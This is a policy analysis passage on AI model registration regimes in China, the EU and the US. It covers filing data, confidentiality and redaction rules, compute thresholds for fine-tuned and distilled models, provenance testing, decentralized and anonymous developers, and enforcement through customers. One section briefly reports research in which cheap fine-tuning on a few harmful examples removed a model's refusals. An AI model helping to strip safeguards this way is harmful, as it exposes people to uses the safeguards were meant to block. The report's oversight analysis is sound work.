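The public part of a register can be useful even if it contains very little about each model. Qian analysed more than 6,000 Chinese records, up to November 2025, from two datasets. The first covers generative AI services, including both new models and products that use existing ones, and Qian used it to see who was building models and where. The second covers "deep synthesis" algorithms, China's term for those that generate text, images, audio or video, and Qian used it to see what the leading developers were making. Qian excluded the separate records on recommendation algorithms.

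Private companies have filed most of the generative AI entries since 2023, though state-owned firms and institutions have become more active. Qian found three models from China Mobile, five from China Telecom and seven from the Inspur group. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had deployed seven customer service assistants.

Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang accounted for more than 80 percent of the models developed and deployed. These places have strong economies and many skilled workers, but their local governments also pay companies to file. Hangzhou, for instance, offers 50 million yuan (about $7 million) for certain foundation models. Qian therefore warns against treating the number of filings as a measure of innovation.

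The leading developers also differed in focus more than the idea of a single race towards general AI suggests. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on large text models. Alibaba had filings in shopping, media and office software, and the four biggest technology companies all offered "virtual humans", which can host sales broadcasts.

Qian argues from these findings that private competition drives Chinese AI more than central planning does. The records support this for services offered to the public. They are much weaker evidence about China as a whole, because they leave out military research and systems that organisations use internally, where the state may well play a larger part. Counting entries also gives a hospital's question-and-answer tool the same weight as DeepSeek.

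The missing updates matter even more to anyone following the most advanced models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, although R1 set off a rush of new filings. Qian lists about ten models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025, all covered by three entries (DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi). The leading developers made fewer new filings that year but kept releasing new versions, so the drop in filings is not evidence that their research slowed.

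The dates are also an unreliable guide to when a model was ready, because they usually fall about three months later and the delay varies. A researcher studying whether a new export control had affected Chinese developers would have to allow for that delay. Qian adds that the data, part of which builds on earlier work by the research firm Trivium China, isn't perfectly clean and may be missing some entries.

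The CAC has documents that Qian did not use, including safety reports and descriptions of model architecture. These would help officials judge which models were most capable, though only as of the time of filing.

### Confidentiality in the EU

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and other authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and information affecting public or national security. They may request only strictly necessary data, must have effective cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

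Deleting documents limits what a thief could take but also makes it harder to study how a company's models have changed. The AI Office might have to ask the company for an old document again, and would depend on the company having kept it unaltered.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because they can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, while regulators must meet a high standard. The critique treats "strictly necessary" as a limit on what authorities may disclose, but Article 78 applies those words to what authorities may request. The concern about unsupported secrecy claims still seems reasonable, since Article 78 doesn't set out how a company should justify one.

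The article also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it. Two regulators that share information this way could find a model that a company had declared to only one of them.

Developers also use EU SEND, the platform for notifications, to submit serious incident reports, safety frameworks and model reports, according to the European Commission. The platform therefore handles both routine notices and some of a developer's most sensitive information.

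### Redaction and public-records law in the United States

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It doesn't automatically have to send that text to the state.

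The FRONTIER Act bill would allow redactions on similar grounds but would require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This is a clear improvement, because an official could see whether a company had removed a real secret or just an embarrassing result. For the licensed verifiers' reports, the federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, could also challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The July text has no equivalent procedure for transparency reports.

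New York could close part of the gap by regulation. The law lets its AI office consider additional reporting requirements, including a requirement to send safety frameworks to the office.

Documents held by a government agency can also become public when a journalist or competitor requests them. The FRONTIER Act bill would exempt the verifiers' reports and supporting material from the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The exemption covers only the bill's section on verifiers, so it would not protect disclosure statements or the unredacted copies of transparency reports. For those documents, companies would have to rely on FOIA's general protection for trade secrets and confidential business information.

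New York exempts reports of critical safety incidents and assessments of internal use from its public-records law. The exemption doesn't expressly include the disclosure statement, so someone could request the list of a private company's owners that it contains, though the company might argue that a general exemption applies.

The FRONTIER Act bill would also restrict access inside government, limiting incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk to staff with "a specific need to know". New York has a similar rule for reports on internal use. However, the federal bill would let any state attorney general opt in to receive the incident and risk reports, and each office that did so would have copies to protect. New York may likewise pass its reports to other agencies, and those copies remain exempt from public-records requests.

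### What a thief could learn

McKernon and colleagues want a registry to be protected against physical and cyber attacks. They worry about exposing hardware locations, test results and the names of people with access to a model, who could become targets. Learning details of a competitor's training could also encourage companies to move faster and take less care.

The US government has failed to protect comparable records before. Companies that held dangerous chemicals had to send the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) details of their holdings, weak points and security plans. In June 2024 the agency disclosed that an intruder had broken into the system that January. It found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but warned that they might have had access to those records. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had stolen background-check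 records on about 21.5 million people.

The damage from a leak would depend on the regime. A leak of New York's statements would expose some owners' names and telephone numbers. A leaked EU notice could reveal that a company was training a large model it hadn't announced, which would interest competitors and investors. A Chinese filing contains the keyword list, so anyone who stole it could work out how to phrase a forbidden question. Senator Warner's bill carries the greatest risk, because the National Security Agency would have the model's weights, and a thief who copied them could run the model.

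A regulator can reduce the risk by leaving sensitive documents with the company, which is roughly how the EU's documentation form works. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to read documents on the premises, without copying them or taking notes, and a legislature could apply similar rules to government inspectors. But officials would then have to visit each company before they could compare several models.

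Hashes could help with documents as well as models. A company would keep each finished report and send the regulator only its hash, so a break-in at the registry would expose only hashes. If officials later asked to read a report, they could recalculate its hash to check whether anyone had changed the text.

### Public or confidential registers

McKernon and colleagues recommend a confidential registry that gives the public only a search page. Such a registry would be quicker to set up than an open one, raise fewer legal questions about publishing protected information, and meet less resistance from developers.

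The search page would be enough for a customer choosing a product, who already knows its name, but far less useful for research. Qian could count filings by place and company because the CAC publishes them. With only a search page, Qian would have had to guess the names of thousands of models. An outsider looking for missing models would have much the same problem, because it is hard to see what a list leaves out without reading it.

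Secrecy is easiest to justify for details such as exact compute figures and test methods, but a register could still publish size in broad ranges like those the EU gives national authorities. Outside researchers could then compare the ranges with their own estimates and tell the regulator about any that looked wrong.

A public list would be much less useful for models that a company hasn't released, because outsiders would rarely know enough to notice that one was missing. For these models, officials would have to depend on their own inspections and on the company's staff and auditors.

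## Fine-tuned and derivative models

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can alter them and offer the result under a new name. Many developers of closed models also let customers pay for a fine-tuned version. A register of only the original models will therefore miss many of the versions people use, but listing every version may make it too long to read. China decides which derivative models need their own entry based on what the company changed. The European Union mainly considers how much compute the change took, while the FRONTIER Act bill would use the total compute behind the finished model.

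### When a changed model counts as a new one

China generally requires a full filing for a public service if its provider has changed a model's weights, even slightly. An application that calls a filed model generally needs only local registration. According to Sabio, local registration may also be enough for a company that writes standing instructions for a filed model, and often for one that connects the model to a document search. Merging two models, or materially changing a model's safety controls, is much more likely to require a full filing.

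Local registrations are growing faster than filings. Sabio reports 598 local registrations and 988 filings by the end of June 2026. By the end of October, the CAC had counted 955 local registrations, up 60 percent, and 1,245 filings, up 26 percent.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines use as an indicator whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it is any other general-purpose model.

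The new provider only has to document its own changes, including any new training data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for systemic-risk models.

A developer can change its own model without limit and not create a new one. Under the Commission's 2025 draft, a developer's own changes would have produced a distinct model once they used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a guide on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

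The FRONTIER Act bill has no separate test for modifiers. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications towards the 10^26 threshold. If fine-tuning a model counts as training it, a small company that fine-tuned an open-weight model already above the threshold could become a frontier developer and have to publish transparency reports. It wouldn't have to register unless it also met the bill's revenue and spending tests.

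### One third of a large model

Take the model from the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A third of that is 1.2 × 10^25. Fine-tuning the model on one billion tokens takes about:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than 0.01 percent of the original. Running at half their top speed, 64 H100 chips would finish the job in less than a day. To reach a third, the company would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, 5,000 times as many. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the EU's indicator roughly tests whether the modifier used a third as much data as the original developer.

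The table shows what would happen if another company changed this model in various ways and offered the result to the public. The Chinese column covers the case where the original model has a filing.

| Change | China | European Union | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add instructions or a document search | Local registration is often enough | No new provider | Total compute stays the same |
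| Fine-tune on 1 billion tokens | Full filing | No new provider, going by compute | Total stays at about 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Train further on 6 trillion tokens | Full filing | New provider, which must notify the Commission | Total rises to 5.0 × 10^25, still below the threshold |
| Merge with another model | Probably a full filing | Unclear | Unclear |

Under the EU's fixed amounts, a company's duties can, oddly, depend on whether it knows the original model's training compute. A company that spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying this model would not become a provider if it knew that figure. If it didn't know the figure and couldn't estimate it, the limit would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the company would have to notify the Commission. The difference between the two limits is much larger for a model just below the systemic-risk tier. If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 3 × 10^24 for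 a modifier that knows this and 3.3 × 10^22 for one that doesn't.

There also seems to be a gap in the notification duty around the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the one-third criterion, and the first company didn't make the modification. It is therefore unclear whether either company has to notify the Commission.

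### Cheap changes that matter

The stronger objection to a compute test is that some important changes need very little compute. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with many requests it had been trained to refuse after being fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. That model is old, and a developer that offers fine-tuning can screen its customers' data, but nobody can screen the data people use once a model's weights are public.

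The European Commission could argue that removing a model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, which would make the modifier a provider regardless of how much compute it used. The Commission's guidelines describe the one-third compute threshold as only "indicative". But the Commission's FAQ presents the threshold as the rule, and a company that had used a tiny fraction of that compute would have little reason to think it had to notify anyone.

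The Commission chose a high limit to spare most developers the burden of becoming providers. It acknowledges that few modifications may reach the limit now, but expects more to do so as companies use more compute to modify models.

A much lower limit could bring in more models than officials have the staff to review. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, passed two million public models in 2025, and more than 100,000 derive from Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Many of the files are experiments or compressed copies that few people will ever use. Spending ten minutes on each of two million entries would take a year's work from about 190 people, more than the AI Office employs.

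A stricter rule is practical in China because the duty covers only services offered to the public, and the country's two lists have about 2,200 entries in total.

### Distillation and merging

These rules depend on officials being able to tell which model a derivative came from, which is often difficult after distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the output of an existing one (the teacher). The student can have its own architecture and random starting weights, so it may gain much of the teacher's ability without containing any of the teacher's weights.

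Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total, although the compute used to generate unpublished answers does. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens of training data for a student with 30 billion parameters:

- Generating the data takes about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Training the student takes about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

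The compute counted for the student model totals about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold, although training the teacher took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If someone had already published the teacher's answers, only the 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the student would count.

A practical reason for leaving out public data is that, as the Commission notes, developers may not be able to tell a model's published answers from other text on the internet. A developer that collects web pages may therefore train partly on several chatbots' output without knowing it, and it would be hard to name one parent for the resulting model.

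Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. It needs no further training and very little computing power. The guidelines count the compute used to produce all the merged weights, but don't explain what to do when the models share an ancestor. Suppose two companies each fine-tune the same model, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each uses another 10^23 FLOP. The merged model's total is 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the ancestor counts once, but 1.22 × 10^25 if it counts twice, which puts the model in the systemic-risk tier. Counting it once seems more sensible, because the ancestor was trained only once.

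### A product that didn't name its base

In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning that it had built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn passed Cursor's traffic through a debugging server and found a shortened form of Kimi's name in the model's internal label. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership.

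Cursor had changed the model a great deal. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on a large dataset of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning. A Cursor executive said publicly that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, which is nine times the EU's threshold for becoming a new provider.

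That comparison may overstate Cursor's share. For models below the systemic-risk tier, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate attempts at each problem, and that compute may not count. Even so, Cursor would exceed the limit if slightly more than a ninth of its compute counted.

Composer 2 may also belong in the systemic-risk tier. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so if Moonshot trained it on more than about 13 trillion tokens, four times its training compute would exceed 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Without a public EU list, outsiders can't check whether Cursor notified the Commission.

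The discovery depended on luck, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may have kept quiet about the base model because of its high valuation as an AI research company and the sensitivity of using a Chinese model. Other companies may have similar reasons to leave a base model out of a registration form.

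### Testing for a common ancestor

Researchers have developed more systematic ways to identify which model another was derived from. For modified models, comparing weights works better than comparing hashes, which match only exact copies. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of the original model's internal arrangement in place, while networks that start from different random numbers end up with different arrangements, even after training on the same data.

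*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used this to test 210 pairs from 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The paper also introduced a version that can match parts of two models with different architectures. Both versions require the weights of both models, which a regulator usually won't have if a company offers its model only online.

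*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a way to detect derivative models from their output alone. The test measures how often two models choose the same next token when given the same prompts. If they agree significantly more often than unrelated models do, the test classifies one as a derivative of the other. In benchmarks covering more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derivatives, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all the derivatives.

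A regulator could use such a test to choose which companies to question, but a positive result would be weak proof on its own. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 models on the market derive from a particular original, and the test wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It would flag eight or nine of the real derivatives and about 20 models that aren't derivatives. The largest models in the benchmarks had 4 billion parameters, so the error rates could be quite different for frontier models.

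Distillation is harder to detect. A student model trained from its own random starting weights would appear unrelated to its teacher in a comparison of weights, because that test detects a shared starting point. The student's answers might still resemble the teacher's, but so might the answers of a model whose developer had used similar public data.

To run these tests, officials need something to compare an unfamiliar model with. A registry could store each model's answers to a secret set of prompts. A leak of those answers would be much less dangerous than a leak of the model's weights. A match would identify the original model, but officials would still have to find out who had modified it.

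### Families, lineage fields and the original developer

The simplest way to keep a register short is to list model families, as McKernon and colleagues suggest, and let developers add new versions to an existing entry. This works well for routine updates, but a large change in ability can go unnoticed within a family, and the approach doesn't cover versions made by other companies.

A lineage field would link those versions to the original. It would require little information, as Peking University's form for AI projects on campus shows. A team that fine-tunes an existing model gives the model's name and official website, and states whether the model is Chinese or foreign and whether the team obtained it through a commercial deal or a free open-source release. The team also states whether the model has a filing and, if so, who made the filing, when, and under what number.

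With this information, officials who discovered a serious flaw in one model could look up the products built on it. Cursor could have provided the information in a single line. A company could still lie about which model it used, but ancestry tests are much more useful for checking a declared parent than for finding an unknown one, because checking a declared parent only requires officials to compare two models.

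Lawmakers can also put some of the responsibility on the original developer. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights or offering a new way to fine-tune it would be a "substantial modification" if it called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would therefore have to consider what others might do with the model before making it easier to modify. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for which changes qualify.

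This suits fine-tuning on the original developer's servers, where the developer holds the weights and could tell officials how many versions it hosts. The Commission's guidelines suggest that control of the weights may determine which company counts as the modifier. After an open-weight release, the developer cannot monitor or recall the derivatives.

A sensible compromise would require companies to file a one-line entry for every derivative they offer commercially, naming the model it was derived from. They would need to file a full entry only if they had used a lot of compute, weakened the safeguards or added a dangerous ability. Companies would have to judge the last two for themselves, so the regulator would need to publish examples. The rule would do little about a person who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result anonymously.

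## Developers that are collectives or anonymous

A registration duty is easy to assign when one company trains a model and sells it under its own name, but harder when hundreds of volunteers train a model together over the internet or when a model appears online without a developer's name.

### Who has to register

The EU's definition of a provider includes individuals, companies, public authorities and any "other body" that develops a model and places it on the market, so a group can be a provider even if it has no legal form. If a collaborative has various people or organisations develop a model for it, the European Commission would usually treat the coordinator as the provider, but might sometimes treat the collaborative itself as the provider. A developer that uploads its model to somebody else's website remains the provider.

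Volunteers could still argue that the Act doesn't apply to them. A model is on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". Giving a model away can count as commercial, but a group with no product, customers or sponsor could reasonably argue that its work is a hobby. The Commission has shown some sympathy for this view. When it set the threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, it disregarded several smaller models because non-commercial groups had trained them only for research.

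A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before releasing a model. This gives the AI Office someone in the EU to deal with, even if the developers live in many different countries. The Act exempts some open-source models from this requirement, but not those with systemic risk.

China's Interim Measures define a provider as an organisation or individual that offers a generative AI service, so an informal group could in principle have to file. But volunteers who only publish a model's weights may not be offering a service. A company that turned those weights into a public chatbot in China would have to file instead.

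In New York, the duty applies to a "large frontier developer", but the penalties apply to "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a model without a disclosure statement. The form in the New York State Senate's text is written for a company with owners, and a volunteer group might have none to list. This problem would rarely arise, because most volunteer groups would earn too little to meet the revenue test in either New York's law or the FRONTIER Act bill.

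### Training a model over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own sites from communities that train a model over the internet. Only in community runs is the developer hard to identify. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method for training across distant sites at ordinary internet speeds, but the developer in that case is plainly Google.

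The main obstacle for volunteers is their slow internet connections. In ordinary training, many chips work on different data and combine their results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, at a typical home upload speed, combining results once for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

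Developers get around this by having participants exchange results less often and send less each time. Each participant trains a copy of the model alone for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of how its parameters changed. Everyone averages the summaries and starts the next round from the same updated model. One method allows up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of participants, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a centralised one.

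Covenant-72B worked this way. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed by a factor of more than 146. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, but no more than 20 contributed to any one round. Anyone could join, but participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Software scored their contributions, and Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency, rewarded the participants.

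A home computer can't hold a model that large. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a run that divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages, so each participant needed to hold only one. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, joining and leaving throughout. Most had consumer graphics cards.

The table also includes Consilience 40B, an earlier run on volunteers' machines, and Marin, an open project that uses donated computing power and whose training anyone can follow online. The compute figures come from the formula 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Marin, P includes only the active parameters.

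| Run | Organisation | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute in FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| Marin 535B-A23B, begun August 2026 | Open Athena | 535 billion, of which 23 billion active | 18 trillion planned | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |

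None of these runs reaches the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and even Marin is at only a fortieth of the American threshold. But three of the four exceed 10^23 FLOP, so the Commission would probably consider the resulting models general-purpose. If those models are available in Europe, it already matters who their provider is, because even open-source providers have some duties under the Act.

Epoch AI found that the amount of computation used in training runs conducted over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that rate, such a run could cross the EU threshold about a year after Covenant-72B. Epoch AI doubts that these networks will catch up with the leading companies this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips. But they could cross a fixed threshold without catching up. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had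 enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

### The organisations behind the volunteers

Each of the four runs had a named organisation behind it. Pluralis ran the service that admitted participants and assigned them to stages, and its servers saved the model's progress. Marin has ten full-time staff, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). The Commission could probably identify a coordinator easily in either case.

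Covenant-72B is a less simple case because Covenant AI ran it on somebody else's network, Bittensor. The company left the network in April 2026 after a public quarrel. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping "effective control" over a network that supposedly had no single owner. Three people manage the network's upgrades, and Dare said that Steeves dominated them and had suspended payments to Covenant's projects. The Block reported the next day that Steeves denied being able to suspend payments.

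A regulator could find someone to write to without settling this quarrel, because Covenant AI's staff had published a paper about the model under their own names. But if the company had denied being the provider, officials would have had to work out who could change or stop the run. Steeves also predicted that Covenant's departure would lead to the first Bittensor projects that "run headless". The providers of such projects could be much harder to identify.

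Informal groups have trained notable models before. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online chat group and released a 20-billion-parameter model in 2022, a year before it became a non-profit. But its leading members were publicly known, and a cloud company provided the chips. There seems to have been no training run yet as large as Covenant-72B's with neither a company nor known organisers.

### Models released without a name

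On 11 March 2026, a free, anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models. RTHK (2026) reports that people suspected it was from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but about a week later it turned out to be from the phone and car maker Xiaomi. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) lists it as a trillion-parameter model and an early test version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. A month earlier, Zhipu AI had claimed another anonymous model, Pony Alpha, as its own five days after it appeared, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*.

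Companies test models anonymously so that their reputation doesn't influence the feedback. One such model, Hunter Alpha, processed more than a trillion tokens, and its users couldn't tell whose servers were logging their prompts.

This kind of anonymity can be compatible with registration. The EU's notice is confidential, so a company could tell the Commission about a model before testing it under another name. OpenRouter also presumably knew who was supplying the model.

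The AI Act's wording is less helpful because it defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark". Read literally, this might not cover a developer that gave no name. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the Act's purpose. The court might also treat a name such as Hunter Alpha as a trademark. The Commission could address the point in its guidelines.

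Xiaomi and Zhipu were likely to come forward because they had products to sell, but someone who wants neither customers nor credit has less reason to. In January 2024, an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a model that the French company Mistral soon acknowledged was a leaked early version of its own. Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers but didn't name the person.

Someone who copies or modifies a model can more plausibly stay anonymous than someone who trains a large one, because a large training run usually involves staff, suppliers and bills.

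### The case against Ooki DAO

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, has sued a group with no legal form, partly for failing to register. A company called bZeroX ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 it handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members make decisions by voting through software on a blockchain. The group was later renamed Ooki DAO. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond regulators' reach.

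The company and its founders settled for $250,000, according to Willkie's *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023). The CFTC then sued the DAO itself. The DAO had no agent to receive legal papers, so the CFTC sent them through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. It later served the two founders. The judge found that the DAO knew about the case and that the CFTC had served it properly.

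Nobody came to court to defend the Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who did would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable.

The CFTC therefore won by default in June 2023. The *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) classes the DAO as an unincorporated association, which makes it a "person" under the commodities law. Cryptocurrency industry groups had filed briefs opposing this classification. The court fined the DAO $643,542 for three violations, including acting as a broker without registering. It also ordered web hosts and domain registrars to take down the DAO's website (CFTC, 2023).

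A regulator could use similar reasoning against a group that trained an AI model, but it would have to decide who belonged to the group. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* explains that the CFTC counted people as members if they voted their tokens. The agency also claimed that each member was liable for the whole group's violations. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* notes that others would treat a DAO as a general partnership, whose members also usually share liability.

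Lending a graphics card to a training run gives someone much less control than voting on how to run it. Even the participants in Covenant-72B, who used expensive hardware, trained on data that the system assigned to them, so it would be hard to argue that they governed the project just by taking part.

The judgment is also a weak precedent, because the court accepted the CFTC's well-pleaded allegations as true when nobody contested them. Taking down a website works better against a trading platform than against an open-weight model, since people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using them.

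### The limits shown by Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash mixes users' cryptocurrency to make it harder to trace. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, including its smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). A district court upheld the sanctions, partly because the contracts earned money for a DAO, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*.

In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. It held that contracts nobody could alter were not the "property" of any foreign person or group, so the sanctions law did not let the Treasury block them. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) points out that the result might be different for contracts that someone can still change.

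Published weights resemble the unalterable contracts because the developer can't recall them. A government that tried to block the weights themselves might face similar arguments, though the court interpreted only one sanctions statute. A registration duty is less open to these arguments because it applies to people. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that the ruling left the Justice Department largely free to prosecute the people and entities involved.

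### Whom to hold responsible

Making every member liable would give officials many people to pursue, but the Ooki case suggests that it also gives members a reason not to come forward, and registration depends on someone doing so.

Holding the organisers responsible seems fairer. A legislature could define an organiser as anyone who chooses the model's design, controls who joins or can stop the run. Pluralis would have qualified. An organiser usually knows the run's total compute, which a volunteer with one graphics card may not.

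A legislature could also require every group to appoint a legal representative before releasing a covered model, as the EU requires of foreign providers. A university or foundation could serve as the representative, signing the filing and passing officials' questions on to the group. Few would agree if this made them liable for everything the model did, so it would make sense to limit their liability to the filing. Groups that wanted to stay anonymous would not appoint anyone.

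Registering small contributors seems the worst option. If every machine in the Pluralis run had belonged to a different person, the regulator would have received 330 forms about one small model. A duty on contributors with data-centre hardware is more practical, because there are fewer of them and they are easier to identify. Before joining, they could check that the organiser had registered, and websites could make the same check before hosting the finished model.

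### Objections from open-source developers

Open-source developers can argue that registration adds nothing when they already work in public. Marin publishes its architecture, data and training progress, and Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes how the team publicly predicted the model's performance. This is far more information than an EU notice contains. But officials still have to know that the project exists and whom to contact about it. For a project this open, the filing could be little more than a link and an email address.

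A stronger objection is that legal duties could drive away volunteers. The prospect of fines or a lawsuit might deter them, though filling in a form wouldn't by itself. Limiting volunteers' liability would help, as would keeping the threshold high enough to exempt small projects. The concern is more serious in the EU, where the same threshold also triggers expensive safety duties that an unpaid group might be unable to meet.

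Some contributors also have good reasons to use a pseudonym, such as a disapproving employer or a hostile government. A register needs only one reliable contact for the project, not their names. New York already leaves contact details out of its published list.

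## Enforcement through app stores and hosting platforms

A regulator may be unable to find an anonymous developer or collect a fine from a foreign one. But these developers' models usually reach users through an app store, a model-hosting website or a cloud company, which a government can regulate much more easily. A law could require those businesses to refuse unregistered models, so that a developer who ignored the regulator would lose customers.

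### Making customers check

McKernon and colleagues would enforce a registry mainly by requiring businesses that use a frontier model to check that it is registered, and fining those that don't. Fines on developers would be a secondary measure. Other industries have similar rules. Banks must verify who their customers are, and US pharmacies must make sure that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. The advantage for a government is that customers do most of the checking, so enforcement depends less on how many inspectors it can afford.

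The registry would give each model a public identification number and its developer a digital certificate, similar to the ones behind the padlock icon in a web browser. The duty to check could start six to twelve months after the registry opened, to give customers time to learn about it. McKernon and colleagues see little point in prosecuting members of the public for using a chatbot, and expect the duty to work best between businesses. For example, a phone maker that risked a large fine would want the developer to guarantee in the contract that its model was registered or didn't need to be.

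That guarantee would matter a great deal, because customers often couldn't tell whether an unlisted model should have been registered. Only models above a compute threshold need an entry in the registry, and a customer who can't find a model there doesn't know how much compute its developer used. A pharmacist doesn't have this problem, because everyone who prescribes controlled drugs needs a licence, so a missing licence is enough reason to refuse. Cautious customers might avoid small developers whose models really are exempt, and a large developer could falsely claim an exemption. A regulator could reduce both risks by also giving registration numbers to exempt models, at least those near the threshold. It would then have each developer's claim in writing and could check it.

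The comparison with web certificates is also imperfect. A browser can check mathematically that it has reached the site named in the certificate, but customers have no equally simple way to check which model is answering their questions on a company's servers. A developer could therefore register one model and serve another.

### China's app stores

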